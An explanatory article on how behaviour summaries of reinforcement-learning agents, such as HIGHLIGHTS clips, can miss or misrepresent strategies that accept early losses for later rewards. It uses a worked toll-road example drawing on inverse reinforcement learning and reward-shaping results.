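# Can summaries of an agent's behaviour show a strategy that accepts losses now for gains later?

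## What is a behaviour summary, and what is a delayed-payoff strategy?

A behaviour summary is a short account of how an artificial agent acts, made from recordings of the agent. It may be a video of a few selected moments, a diagram, or some lines of text. Most of the agents discussed here learn by reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually settles on behaviour that earns a high total. Because the goal is a high total, an agent may learn a delayed-payoff strategy, in which it loses points for a while in order to earn more later. Such a strategy is hard to summarise because the losses and the gains that justify them can be far apart in the recording.

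### States, rewards and returns

A standard textbook example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At every step the robot is in some *state*, which is the information it uses to decide what to do. In the simplest version, the state is only whether the battery is high or low. The robot then takes an *action*, which is to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or drive home to recharge. It then receives a *reward* of 1 point for each can, −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue it, and 0 for recharging.

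The *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy. In general π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, so a policy may involve chance. An agent that follows its policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards in the order in which they occurred:

s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, a₁, r₂, s₂, …

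The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards weighted by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

A reward of 10 that arrives two steps after the next reward adds 10γ² to the return, which is 8.1 points at γ = 0.9 and 2.5 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives more weight to later rewards. The return can also be written as Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, which is the next reward plus the discounted return from the following step on. A delayed-payoff strategy accepts a smaller next reward to get a larger return afterwards.

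Finally, the *Q-value* of an action is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Here E is the average over all chance outcomes. When the robot's battery is low, recharging earns nothing immediately, while waiting by the door would bring in some cans. Recharging can still have the higher Q-value, because a full battery makes many later searches possible. A robot that drives past a can on its way to the charger is following a very small-scale delayed-payoff strategy.

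### Why people want summaries, and what forms they take

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, name three situations in which a person needs to know in advance how an agent behaves. The person may have to choose between interchangeable systems, work alongside one (as a surgeon does with a surgical robot), or decide how much autonomy to give it. Nobody can list what the agent does in every state for any realistic task. A self-driving car's state includes speed, weather, road conditions and readings from several kinds of sensor, and even an experienced driver has never met or imagined many of the combinations.

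Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give two reasons why playing back full recordings, the obvious alternative to a summary, works badly. Much of what an agent goes through is uninteresting, such as an hour in a traffic jam. Long recordings also take so much time to watch that viewers give up or stop paying attention, and so may miss the states that matter. Their model for a summary is the scouting video, in which a sports agency cuts a player's season down to a few minutes.

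Such a video is the first of three forms that a summary can take. It consists of *clips*, each a run of consecutive states and actions that the viewer sees as one piece. Amir and Amir define a summary as a set of k such runs, which they call trajectories, each l steps long. They prefer runs to single states because a viewer learns almost nothing from one second of a self-driving car's behaviour. Their HIGHLIGHTS algorithm cuts its clips around decisions where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

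The second form is a diagram of stages. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reproduces one by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, who summarise a policy as landmarks (conditions that the agent seeks to reach) with arrows showing the order among them. The policy graph is a related kind of diagram. Each node is a group of similar states, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. Saulières classes the policy graph as a method for making the environment readable, but it can serve just as well as a summary.

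The third form is written text. *Agent Strategy Summarization*, an earlier sketch by Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), suggested that video suits physical agents such as cars and household robots, but that people may prefer text for a virtual agent such as an investment adviser. The text would typically consist of rules that apply to whole sets of states. Most research so far shows the agent's behaviour instead of describing it in text. Saulières counts 29 works on policy summaries up to 2024 and has no separate group for text. Thirteen of the works present sequences of states and actions, eight present critical states, six score the influence of each input on the policy, and two compare policies.

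### Strategy summarisation as a research problem

The 2019 paper by Amir and colleagues gave the field its framing, and Saulières opens the treatment of policy summaries with it. They distinguish strategy summarisation from the explanation of single decisions. An explanation of one decision gives the reasons why a medical agent prescribed a certain drug to a certain patient, after the fact; a summary describes, before the agent acts, which treatments it would assign to patients in various conditions. They divide the work into three components. State extraction picks the situations to show, state representation turns the agent's internal data into something that a person can read, and the interface presents the result and lets the user ask for more. In formal terms, someone with access to a simulator of the agent chooses a set of state-action pairs,

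T = ⟨(s₁, a₁), …, (sₖ, aₖ)⟩,

where k is a fixed budget, or else looks for the smallest set that meets some guarantee, for example that it covers the state space. A good summary on their account covers the states likely to interest the user, is short enough to review, fits the user's purpose, and supplies context such as how often each situation arises.

Amir and colleagues write that extraction should take account of the sequence of decisions, the transitions between states and the rewards, but their formal definition omits information that matters for delayed-payoff strategies. The set T contains no rewards and does not link one pair to another. A summary can therefore satisfy the definition with one pair from the start of a long plan and one from its end, without any way for the viewer to tell that they belong together. Amir and Amir use clips of consecutive steps, which links the steps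 within each clip but does not link the clips to each other.

### The toll road

A small example makes the problem exact. At the start an agent has two options. It can take 1 point and stop, or it can enter a toll road of 20 steps that cost 1 point each and end in a prize of 50. The first option has a return of 1 whatever the discount factor. On the road, the first toll counts in full and the twentieth has weight γ¹⁹, and the prize comes one step later with weight γ²⁰. The return for entering is therefore

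50γ²⁰ − (1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ),

where the second term is the discounted sum of the 20 tolls. Without discounting the road yields a clear profit of 30 points. With discounting, the prize shrinks much faster than the tolls do, because it lies at the far end.

| γ | Prize, discounted | Tolls, discounted | Return for entering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40.90 | 18.21 | 22.69 | enter |
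| 0.95 | 17.92 | 12.83 | 5.09 | enter |
| 0.93 | 11.71 | 10.94 | 0.77 | take the point |
| 0.90 | 6.08 | 8.78 | −2.71 | take the point |

The best choice switches near γ = 0.931. Just below that value, the road still has a positive return, but a smaller one than the single point available at the entrance. Two agents with the same rewards and the same road can therefore behave in opposite ways, each correctly for its own discount factor. An observer may see neither the rewards nor the discount factor, which is one reason observed behaviour is ambiguous.

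A Q-value counts only future rewards and losses, so late in the plan it doesn't show the tolls the agent has already paid. This affects every method that relies on Q-values. With γ = 0.95, entering the road is worth 5.09 at the entrance. The return from that point on is 21.9 after ten tolls and 46.5 just before the last one. Even the agent with γ = 0.9, which would never choose to enter, would expect a return of 10.9 if someone placed it at the halfway mark.

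### Late rewards, real losses and risks

Three situations look similar in a recording, but a summary needs to show different things for each. In the simplest, the reward only comes late. If the road has no tolls and there is no point to collect at the entrance, the agent walks 20 steps without gaining or losing anything, then collects 50 points. It has sacrificed nothing, so a summary that omits the walk leaves out only the wait.

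In games, a move often looks like a loss but doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Designers of a chess program normally give it a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. If the program gives up its queen to force mate, a spectator sees a sacrifice, but the program has lost no reward. The same holds in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the goal, whichever way it drives. Backing up visibly moves the car away from the goal, but it loses no more reward than a failed push forward would.

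On the toll road, the agent accepts a real loss for a later gain. It loses 20 points it could have kept and gives up one more it could have had. The robot on its way to the charger loses no points, but it gives up cans it could have collected in the meantime, which is also a real loss. Whether a loss is real therefore depends on the reward function and the agent's alternatives, and a picture of the behaviour may show neither.

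Taking a risk for a later gain is a different case. If the tolls were replaced by 20 free steps, and the road ended in a prize of 50 or a loss of 20 with equal probability, the expected return at γ = 0.95 would be about 5.4. This is close to the return of the toll road, so the agent would enter here as well. But each trajectory would contain either the prize or the loss, never both. A summary of this policy therefore has to convey the odds, either by showing several examples in fair proportion or by stating a number, whereas one complete trajectory is enough for the toll road. A single clip would make entering the road look either risk-free or like a mistake, depending on the outcome it showed.

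Exploration, in which an agent acts to gain information rather than to collect the best reward currently known, can resemble any of these. The information may not lead to reward until much later, if at all.

### What a summary has to preserve

A summary preserves a delayed-payoff strategy if it shows the early loss, the later gain, and the link between them. The viewer must be able to tell that the agent gave up reward. On the toll road, this means recognising the tolls as tolls and, ideally, seeing the point that the agent declined. The viewer also needs to see the prize and have some idea of its size, since a prize of 15 would not make up for 20 tolls.

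The link is the hardest of the three to pin down. At a minimum, the viewer should be able to tell that the loss and the gain belong to the same trajectory, in that order. That alone is weak evidence, because an agent may blunder early and recover later by luck. A stronger link shows the viewer that the agent could not have reached the gain without the earlier losses. Methods that explain one action at a time tend to miss this. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that a map of the features behind an action does not clarify how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective. They add that researchers in automated planning have long had causal links for this purpose. A causal link records how one action in a plan relates to another, which helps to justify the action's part in the plan's success.

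Simple summaries of the toll road fail in different ways. A clip of the first five steps shows five losses but no reason for them. Adding a second clip of the prize shows both the losses and the gain, but viewers may think the clips come from different games. A diagram with arrows from "entrance" to "tolls" to "prize" shows the order, but it may omit the amounts viewers need to judge whether the trade is worthwhile. The sentence "the agent pays 20 tolls of 1 point to reach a prize of 50" gives the losses, the gain and the link between them, but a writer can assert a link that the agent's policy does not contain.

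Whether people take in what a summary contains is a separate question that requires experiments. Amir and colleagues propose several measures, including asking people what the agent will do in situations they have not seen, asking them about its goals, having them pick the better of several agents, and checking whether they are more confident when they are more accurate. People can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, someone who has seen only the prize clip might correctly pick the toll-road agent as the higher scorer without knowing that it pays to reach the prize.

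## Why can a short stretch of behaviour mislead about what an agent is after?

An observer watches the toll-road agent for ten steps in the middle of the road. The recording starts after the entrance and stops before the prize, so it shows ten toll payments and nothing else. Assume that the agent can leave the road at any toll booth without further cost, since otherwise the payments would show only that it had no choice. (An agent with γ = 0.95 never wants to leave, so the option changes none of its returns.)

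At least four explanations fit the agent's toll payments. The agent may be far-sighted and heading for a prize that the observer cannot see. Its reward function may give it 1 point for every toll it pays, so that paying is its goal. It may want to keep its points but plan badly, and have misjudged a road that perhaps ends in a prize of only 5 points. Or it may be exploring, and paying to find out what lies at the end.

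These explanations predict the same ten payments but different behaviour elsewhere. If the toll rises from 1 point to 3, the discounted tolls total 38.5 points and the discounted prize is worth 17.9, so the far-sighted agent takes the single point at the entrance. An agent that likes paying still enters. The explorer may make the trip only once, and nobody can predict what the bad planner will do without knowing what kind of mistake it makes. People who use a summary to decide how much autonomy to give an agent need these predictions.

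### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) formalises the observer's task as inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and identified the size of that set as a central difficulty, which they call degeneracy. The most extreme example is a reward of zero everywhere, which is always a possible answer because every policy is optimal under it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. On the toll road, it would mean that the agent pays because nothing makes any difference to it.

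*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes another reward that always fits the observed behaviour. It gives the agent a positive amount for the action seen in each state and zero for any other action. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the rewards that fit, the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This rules out the all-zero reward, under which every policy does equally well, but not a reward for paying tolls, under which paying beats leaving at every booth.

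How much the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who wants to imitate an agent can use any inferred reward that helps them do so, whereas someone who wants to understand its motives needs the true one. IRL can be very useful for imitation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be its largest published application, which estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Success there only requires better routes, which more than one reward function could produce. Someone viewing a behaviour summary usually wants to understand the agent, so a reward that only reproduces its actions is not enough.

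### How to remove the loss without changing the behaviour

A technique known as reward shaping shows precisely what this ambiguity does to a delayed-payoff strategy. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, its *potential*, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward at every step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory that starts in s₀, the extra terms add up to

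[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next one. If the potential is zero where the trajectory ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence this amount, because it is already in s₀ when it chooses. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same constant, so the best policy does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also credits them with showing that no other additive change to the reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

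Now let the potential be V*(s), the highest return that the agent can expect from state s, and let Q* be the Q-value under the best policy. The average new reward for an action becomes

R(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This difference is the *advantage* of the action. It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for anything worse.

On the toll road with γ = 0.95, V* is 5.09 at the entrance and 6.41 after the first toll. The new reward for entering is −1 + 0.95 × 6.41 − 5.09, which comes to 0. Taking the point ends the trajectory, so its new reward is 1 − 5.09 = −4.09. The table compares the original reward with this shaped version and with a reward for paying.

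| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Reward for paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the point at the entrance | 1 | −4.09 | 0 |
| Pay a toll | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave the road after ten tolls | 0 | −21.91 | 0 |
| Collect the prize | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With any of these rewards, an agent with γ = 0.95 enters the road and pays all 20 tolls. Under the shaped reward, the tolls and the prize are all worth 0, and doing anything else is penalised. Even an agent with γ = 0 would take the road, since 0 is better than −4.09. The same actions therefore sacrifice immediate reward for a later gain under one reward function, while under another each action is the best immediate choice.

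A recording of actions alone, however long, therefore cannot show that an agent accepted a loss. An observer who watched the whole trip from the entrance to the prize would still face the same three columns. To recognise the tolls as losses, the observer would need information about the rewards or have to guess from appearances.

A similar shaped reward could arise in practice, although a designer would have to know V* in advance to write down this exact one. Designers add shaping rewards to help agents learn faster, and a small bonus for each step of progress along the road could easily cancel the tolls without the designer calculating V*.

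The ambiguity also extends beyond shaping. The reward for paying in the last column explains the behaviour as well as the original reward does, but is not a shaped version of it.

An observer can learn more from an agent whose choices vary. Cao and colleagues study agents that receive a bonus for randomness, so they take each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where λ sets the size of the bonus. Such an agent takes better actions more often, so its action frequencies reveal the differences between Q-values. But Cao and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of these probabilities doesn't identify the reward function, because for any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. In the toll road example, the agent chooses between two actions at 20 points, so there are 40 rewards to infer. The policy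 provides only 20 independent numbers, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

In their analysis, this happens because behaviour depends only on the Q-value, which combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. Cao and colleagues add that many IRL methods implicitly assume a short-sighted agent, because they model the probability of an action as depending only on the immediate reward. Someone who applied such a method to the ten payments would conclude that the agent likes to pay.

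### Separating what an agent wants from how well it plans

So far this section has assumed that the agent plans well, or at least that its errors follow a known formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They write about inferring human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They describe the agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and errors. Their observer knows the complete policy and tries to recover the pair (p, R) from it.

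They first show that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy will fit any reward. They then construct three odd but valid pairs of planner and reward function that each fit the toll-road agent's behaviour. The agent may want nothing and have a planner that happens to pay tolls. It may want exactly the action it takes at each step, and plan one step ahead. Or it may dislike every action it takes and have a planner that always picks the worst one.

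Armstrong and Mindermann's other main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not help to choose between pairs that fit equally well. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function generates the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three odd pairs consists of little more than the policy and a few lines of code, so all three are close to this minimum. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines. The explanation that an agent wants points and pursues them sensibly is therefore about as simple as the explanation that it wants to lose points and consistently works against its own wishes.

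The theorem holds for programming languages in which these operations are short, as they should be in most ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the description people would find reasonable is more complex than the odd ones because it has to specify the size of every bias.

To get any further, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's mistakes. Viewers of the same ten-step clip also rely on them. A viewer who thinks that no agent would pay ten tolls for nothing assumes that the agent is competent, while one who calls the payments a blunder assumes that it wants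 to keep its points and has no good reason to spend them.

The result is less damaging for artificial agents than for people, because somebody usually wrote the reward function and can inspect the program. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confident manner that he will. Calling fits both motives, but the calculations behind it differ, so someone who could read her algorithm might tell which motive she had. This works only if the variables in the algorithm represent what their names suggest.

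People who make behaviour summaries can often inspect the agent, but viewers cannot, so the ambiguity viewers face comes partly from what the makers leave out.

### Ways to narrow down the reward

Watching more than one agent can also help observers infer what an agent is after. With the original rewards, an agent with γ = 0.95 enters the toll road and one with γ = 0.90 does not. Either a reward for paying the toll or the shaped reward in the table would have led both agents to enter. When only the more patient agent enters, that is evidence that something valuable lies far ahead.

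Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. An observer can usually determine the reward, up to a constant, from the policies of two agents that share a reward function but have different discount factors or act in environments that work differently. The two cases must differ enough for their effects to be separable, and the agents must choose with the known kind of randomness described above. The observer must also know each agent's policy in every state, its discount factor and how its environment responds, and a ten-step clip provides almost none of this information.

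*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tests what happens when the observer does not know the agents' discount factors, trying every combination of values in steps of 0.01. With the full set of expert agents in each test domain, only the correct discount factors had a reward function that reproduced all the policies. Every combination had one when there were just two experts in a toy domain, and about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. A second agent's behaviour therefore removed much of the ambiguity only if the observer already knew how patient both agents were.

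The toll road shows how much a wrong discount factor can mislead an observer. Suppose the observer sees the agent enter, knows the size of the tolls and of the declined point, and wants to work out how large the prize must be.

| Assumed γ | Smallest prize that justifies entering |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 23.5 |
| 0.95 | 38.6 |
| 0.90 | 80.5 |
| 0.50 | over 3 million |
| 0 | no prize is large enough |

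The actual prize is 50. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 instead of the true 0.95 will estimate the prize at 80 or more. An observer who assumes that the agent considers only the next reward must conclude that it values the losses themselves.

Skalse and Abate call this kind of error *misspecification*, meaning that the observer has the wrong model of how a reward function leads to behaviour. They argue that some misspecification is unavoidable with humans. Most IRL research, for example, assumes that a delay reduces the value of a reward by the same factor at every step, whereas behavioural studies suggest that people discount the near future steeply and the far future less so. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward. They derive exact conditions under which the inference still works for three common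 models: agents that always choose the best action, agents that choose better actions more often, and agents that trade reward against randomness.

However, irrational behaviour can help an observer infer what an agent is after, if the observer knows how it departs from rationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with different biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated belief in their own control over events. One set of experiments used 20 random environments, each with ten states, and 64 possible reward functions. A program that knew the bias watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated how probable each reward function was. For every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, there was some strength at which the program, given enough steps, inferred the reward better than it could from fully rational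 behaviour. This advantage grew with the number of steps watched.

In their driving simulation, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not it likes high speed. A short-sighted driver reveals its preference, because it starts to pass on the right if it likes speed and otherwise merges and stays in its lane. Similarly, on the toll road, watching an agent with γ = 0.95 doesn't show whether the prize is 50 or 100, since it enters in either case. An agent with γ = 0.90 reveals the prize by its one decision at the entrance, because it takes the point if the prize is 50 and enters if the prize is 100, which gives the road a return of 3.4.

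Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that wrongly treated a systematically biased person as rational apart from random slips. Its conclusions could be worse than the guess it started with before seeing any behaviour. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that allowed only for random slips. The people were simulated, each with a single bias, which is easier to model than the mixture found in a real person. The maker of an artificial agent often knows its discount factor, so a summary could tell viewers how far ahead the agent looks. This would help them interpret behaviour that is otherwise ambiguous.

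### Noise, deliberate exploration and unfinished learning

Of the four explanations for the ten tolls, exploration is the least well defined, because three different things can look like it.

The simplest reason is that some of the agent's actions may be random. Q-learning, a standard method by which an agent learns Q-values from experience, is certain to reach the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Rawat and Rust explain that the agent therefore has to keep taking actions that look worse. Under the common ε-greedy policy, the agent takes the action it currently rates highest with probability 1 − ε and another action with probability ε. Unless ε shrinks to zero, the agent's behaviour never quite matches the policy it is trying to learn.

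Noise of this type produces isolated mistakes. If an agent prefers to leave the road and ε is 0.1, it will wrongly pay a toll on one visit in ten. The chance that it pays ten tolls in a row by accident is one in ten billion. One odd step in a short clip may therefore well be noise, but a consistent run of them almost certainly has another cause, even if the observer cannot tell which.

With other kinds of randomness, it is unclear why the agent's behaviour varies. IRL researchers often suppose that the agent directly prefers some randomness, while economists who study the same problem usually suppose that it always makes the best choice but knows things the observer does not. Rawat and Rust show that, under standard assumptions, both accounts lead to the same formula for the probability of each action. If an agent pays the toll on three visits out of ten, an observer cannot tell from the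 frequencies whether it acts partly at random or had a good reason to pay on those three visits.

In deliberate exploration, by contrast, the agent accepts a loss to learn something useful. Suppose that the toll-road agent knows the tolls but not the prize, which is equally likely to be 50 or nothing and stays the same on later visits. With γ = 0.95, the expected return of a single trip is −3.87, so an agent that comes only once should take the point. Now suppose that it returns several times, with no discounting between visits to keep the sum simple. If the first trip reveals a prize, every later trip returns 5.09. If it doesn't, the agent takes the point from then on. Over three visits, trying the road has an expected total return of 2.2, compared with 3 for always taking the point. Over four visits, the totals are 5.3 and 4, so the agent should try the road.

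On half of these trips, the agent finds no prize. A recording of one would show an agent that paid 20 tolls and received nothing, although the decision to enter was right. The agent gained information, but this benefit is visible only on later visits, when it stays off the road. Researchers can model this by making the agent's beliefs part of its state, as Rawat and Rust note in discussing the *multi-armed bandit*, the classic problem of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Exploration is then a delayed-payoff strategy like any other, except that a camera cannot record the beliefs that link the loss to the gain.

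An agent that is still learning may pay tolls for a third reason. Its Q-value for the road may be too high because it has not yet had enough experience to correct the estimate. It is choosing the action it currently rates highest, so the payments are neither random nor an attempt to learn. An observer can't distinguish it from the bad planner unless the recording continues long enough for the agent to improve.

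### What an agent's learning history adds

Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes the agent is already an expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) instead describes a setting called Learning from a Learner, which uses the way the agent's behaviour changes. The observer sees successive policies and some trajectories from each, and looks for a reward function that explains every step from one policy to the next, assuming the learner was trying to increase its return.

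Watching the agent learn rules out some explanations that a finished policy does not. An agent whose rewards are all zero has no reason to change its policy, so if it learns to prefer the road, something must be rewarding it. The order of events can also help. If an agent learns only from the original rewards and starts out expecting nothing from any action, the road brings it only losses until it reaches the prize, so it cannot come to prefer the road before then. A recording in which the agent avoids the road, reaches the prize by chance and then begins to enter regularly is good evidence that it pays the tolls for the sake of the prize.

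The evidence still depends on assumptions about how the agent learns. Shaping shifts the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so it does not alter which policy changes are improvements. A learner that follows the slope of its expected return would therefore make the same updates with or without the shaping terms. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for learners that use Q-values. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout as one that receives only the original rewards but starts with Q-values set according to the potential. Under a broad class of policies, their behaviour is indistinguishable. An agent that starts choosing the toll road early may therefore have a reward that cancels the tolls, or it may have started with high Q-values for the road.

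Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to an agent's learning history. In their framework, an agent's state can include its whole past, so a complete record of learning is another policy for the observer to explain. Inference becomes possible once the observer also assumes that the agent changes in the direction of higher reward. In their terms, this is a normative assumption, though for an artificial agent someone can check it against the training program.

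*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an observer can learn under weaker and stronger assumptions of this kind. In its example, someone using a film recommendation system tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. If the system treated every early choice as a preference, it would misjudge what the user likes. In the paper's model, the learner receives rewards as it acts, but the observer sees only its states and actions, not the rewards.

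The weaker assumption is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average shortfall per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then identify good behaviour with a simple rule, which is to assume that the best action in each state is the one the learner took there most recently. The resulting policy does almost as well as the learner. But no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards, because for any method there is some no-regret learner on which the method's total error keeps growing in proportion to the time observed. On the toll road, the observer would eventually find out that entering is better than taking the point, but could not count on finding out that each toll is a loss of 1 or that the prize is 50.

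The stronger assumption is that the learner takes better actions more often, according to the exponential formula given earlier, and that its estimates converge on the truth. An observer can then learn from its mistakes, because it chooses a slightly worse action more often than a much worse one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who averages the action frequencies can estimate the Q-values with an average error that shrinks over time. The rewards still have to meet a normalising condition, because adding a constant to all of them would leave the frequencies unchanged. As in the work of Cao and colleagues, the observer needs a further step to separate the Q-values into present losses and future gains.

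Summaries made only from the finished agent omit most of this evidence. After training, designers often switch off exploration and let the agent take its highest-rated action every time. It then always makes the same choice in a given state, so readers can't use the frequency of each choice to judge how close the alternatives were. The summaries also leave out the trips that found no prize. If the agent learned from 20 wasted tolls that a road leads nowhere, the summary shows it walking past the entrance but not the tolls it paid to learn this.

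If viewers are told that the clips show a trained agent with exploration switched off, they can rule out random exploration and unfinished learning as explanations for its behaviour. The agent may still be exploring deliberately, because some trained agents start each run in a new and partly unknown environment and have to use the early steps to find out where the rewards are.

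## How do highlight clips get chosen, and what do they cut off?

The people who make a summary can usually see the agent's Q-values, which its viewers cannot. HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's algorithm, uses these values to choose which moments of a recording to show. A Q-value includes expected future rewards, so the algorithm can choose a moment that matters because of a much later reward. But viewers see only a fixed-length clip around that moment, and the clip may end before the reward arrives.

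### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

The algorithm gives each state a score, its *state importance*:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the difference between the agent's estimated returns for the best and worst available actions. Amir and Amir illustrate it with a car. Missing a highway exit can cause a long delay, so the state before the exit has high importance. The state before a turn in a city has low importance if taking the next turn instead leads to a similar arrival time.

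The score is older than behaviour summaries. Saulières traces it to work by Clouse in 1996, and Amir and Amir took it from research on agents that teach other agents. A teacher that can give only limited advice should save it for states where a wrong action would lose the most. To do this, the teacher needs to compare the actions within a state, but it doesn't need to show anyone how one decision leads to the next.

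With the settings that Amir and Amir used for the game Ms. Pac-Man, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the agent in a simulation and keep the 40 most recent states in memory, with the actions taken in them.
2. Calculate I(s) for each new state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, start a clip for this state. If it already has five, start one only if the state scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, and delete that clip.
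4. Let the agent act for ten more steps, then save the 40 states in memory as the clip. It contains 29 states before the important one, the important state itself and 10 states after it.
5. Leave a gap of 50 states after the important one before considering another state, so that clips do not overlap.
6. Stop after 50 simulations.

In Ms. Pac-Man, important states include those where Pac-Man is very close to a ghost or has a chance to eat a power pellet. A pellet earns 50 points and lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for 200 points each, so a detour to reach one is a small delayed-payoff strategy. Because the ghosts stay edible only briefly, a clip of 40 states has a good chance of showing both the detour and the payoff.

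Amir and Amir designed the algorithm to work online, selecting clips while the agent is acting. This saves time and memory, but the algorithm cannot go back. Once it has started a clip, it ignores the states in the gap, however high they would score. Amir and Amir note that an offline version, which searches finished recordings, would be easy to build. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) worked this way in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extracting the summary states from saved recordings of 2,000 simulated highway drives.

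### The score looks further ahead than the clip

A clip ends ten states after the important state, but the Q-values used to score that state also include later rewards. For an agent with γ = 0.95 that earns the same reward at every step, 57% of the return from the important state onwards comes after the clip ends. With γ = 0.99, the share is 90%. The algorithm may therefore select a moment because of rewards that viewers never see.

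The score also measures how much is at stake, but not whether it is a gain or a loss. Suppose the toll road has no exits, so an agent that enters has to pay all 20 tolls. At γ = 0.95, entering has a return of 5.09 and taking the point has a return of 1, so the entrance scores 4.09. Without the prize, entering would have a return of −12.83, so the agent would take the point and the entrance would score 13.83. A viewer who knew only that the algorithm rated the entrance as important could not tell whether the road led to a prize.

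### What a clip shows of the toll road

None of the cited studies used the toll road, but their published settings are enough to calculate what a clip of it would contain. The calculation below assumes γ = 0.95 and an offline version of HIGHLIGHTS, which finds the highest-scoring state in a finished recording and cuts a clip around it, with up to 29 states before it and up to 10 after.

In the first case, the agent can leave the road at any point for a return of 0, so the importance of each state after the entrance equals the return from continuing. Importance is 4.09 at the entrance, 6.41 after the first toll, 21.9 after ten tolls and 50 at the prize. The algorithm therefore builds the clip around the prize. The clip has room for 29 earlier states and the trip has only 20, so it covers the whole road, from the decision to enter to the prize.

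On a longer road, with 60 tolls and a prize of 500, entering has a return of 3.96, which is still better than taking the point. Importance again rises all the way to the prize, but the clip goes back only 29 states. It shows the last 29 tolls and the prize, and omits the first 31 tolls and the decision to enter, which is the only decision that distinguishes the patient agent from the impatient one. When the clip starts, the rest of the road has a return of 97.5, and even an agent with γ = 0.90 would continue.

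If the original road of 20 tolls has no exits, the agent has only one possible action at each booth, so the best and worst actions are the same and the booth's importance is 0. Only the entrance has a positive score, so the clip starts there and ends ten states later, after eleven tolls but before the prize. The entrance scores 4.09 only because the agent expects the prize, but viewers see the agent turn down a point and then lose eleven.

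| Road | Highest score | What the clip shows | Decision to enter | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tolls, prize of 50, exits | 50, at the prize | all 20 tolls and the prize | shown | shown |
| 60 tolls, prize of 500, exits | 500, at the prize | the last 29 tolls and the prize | missing | shown |
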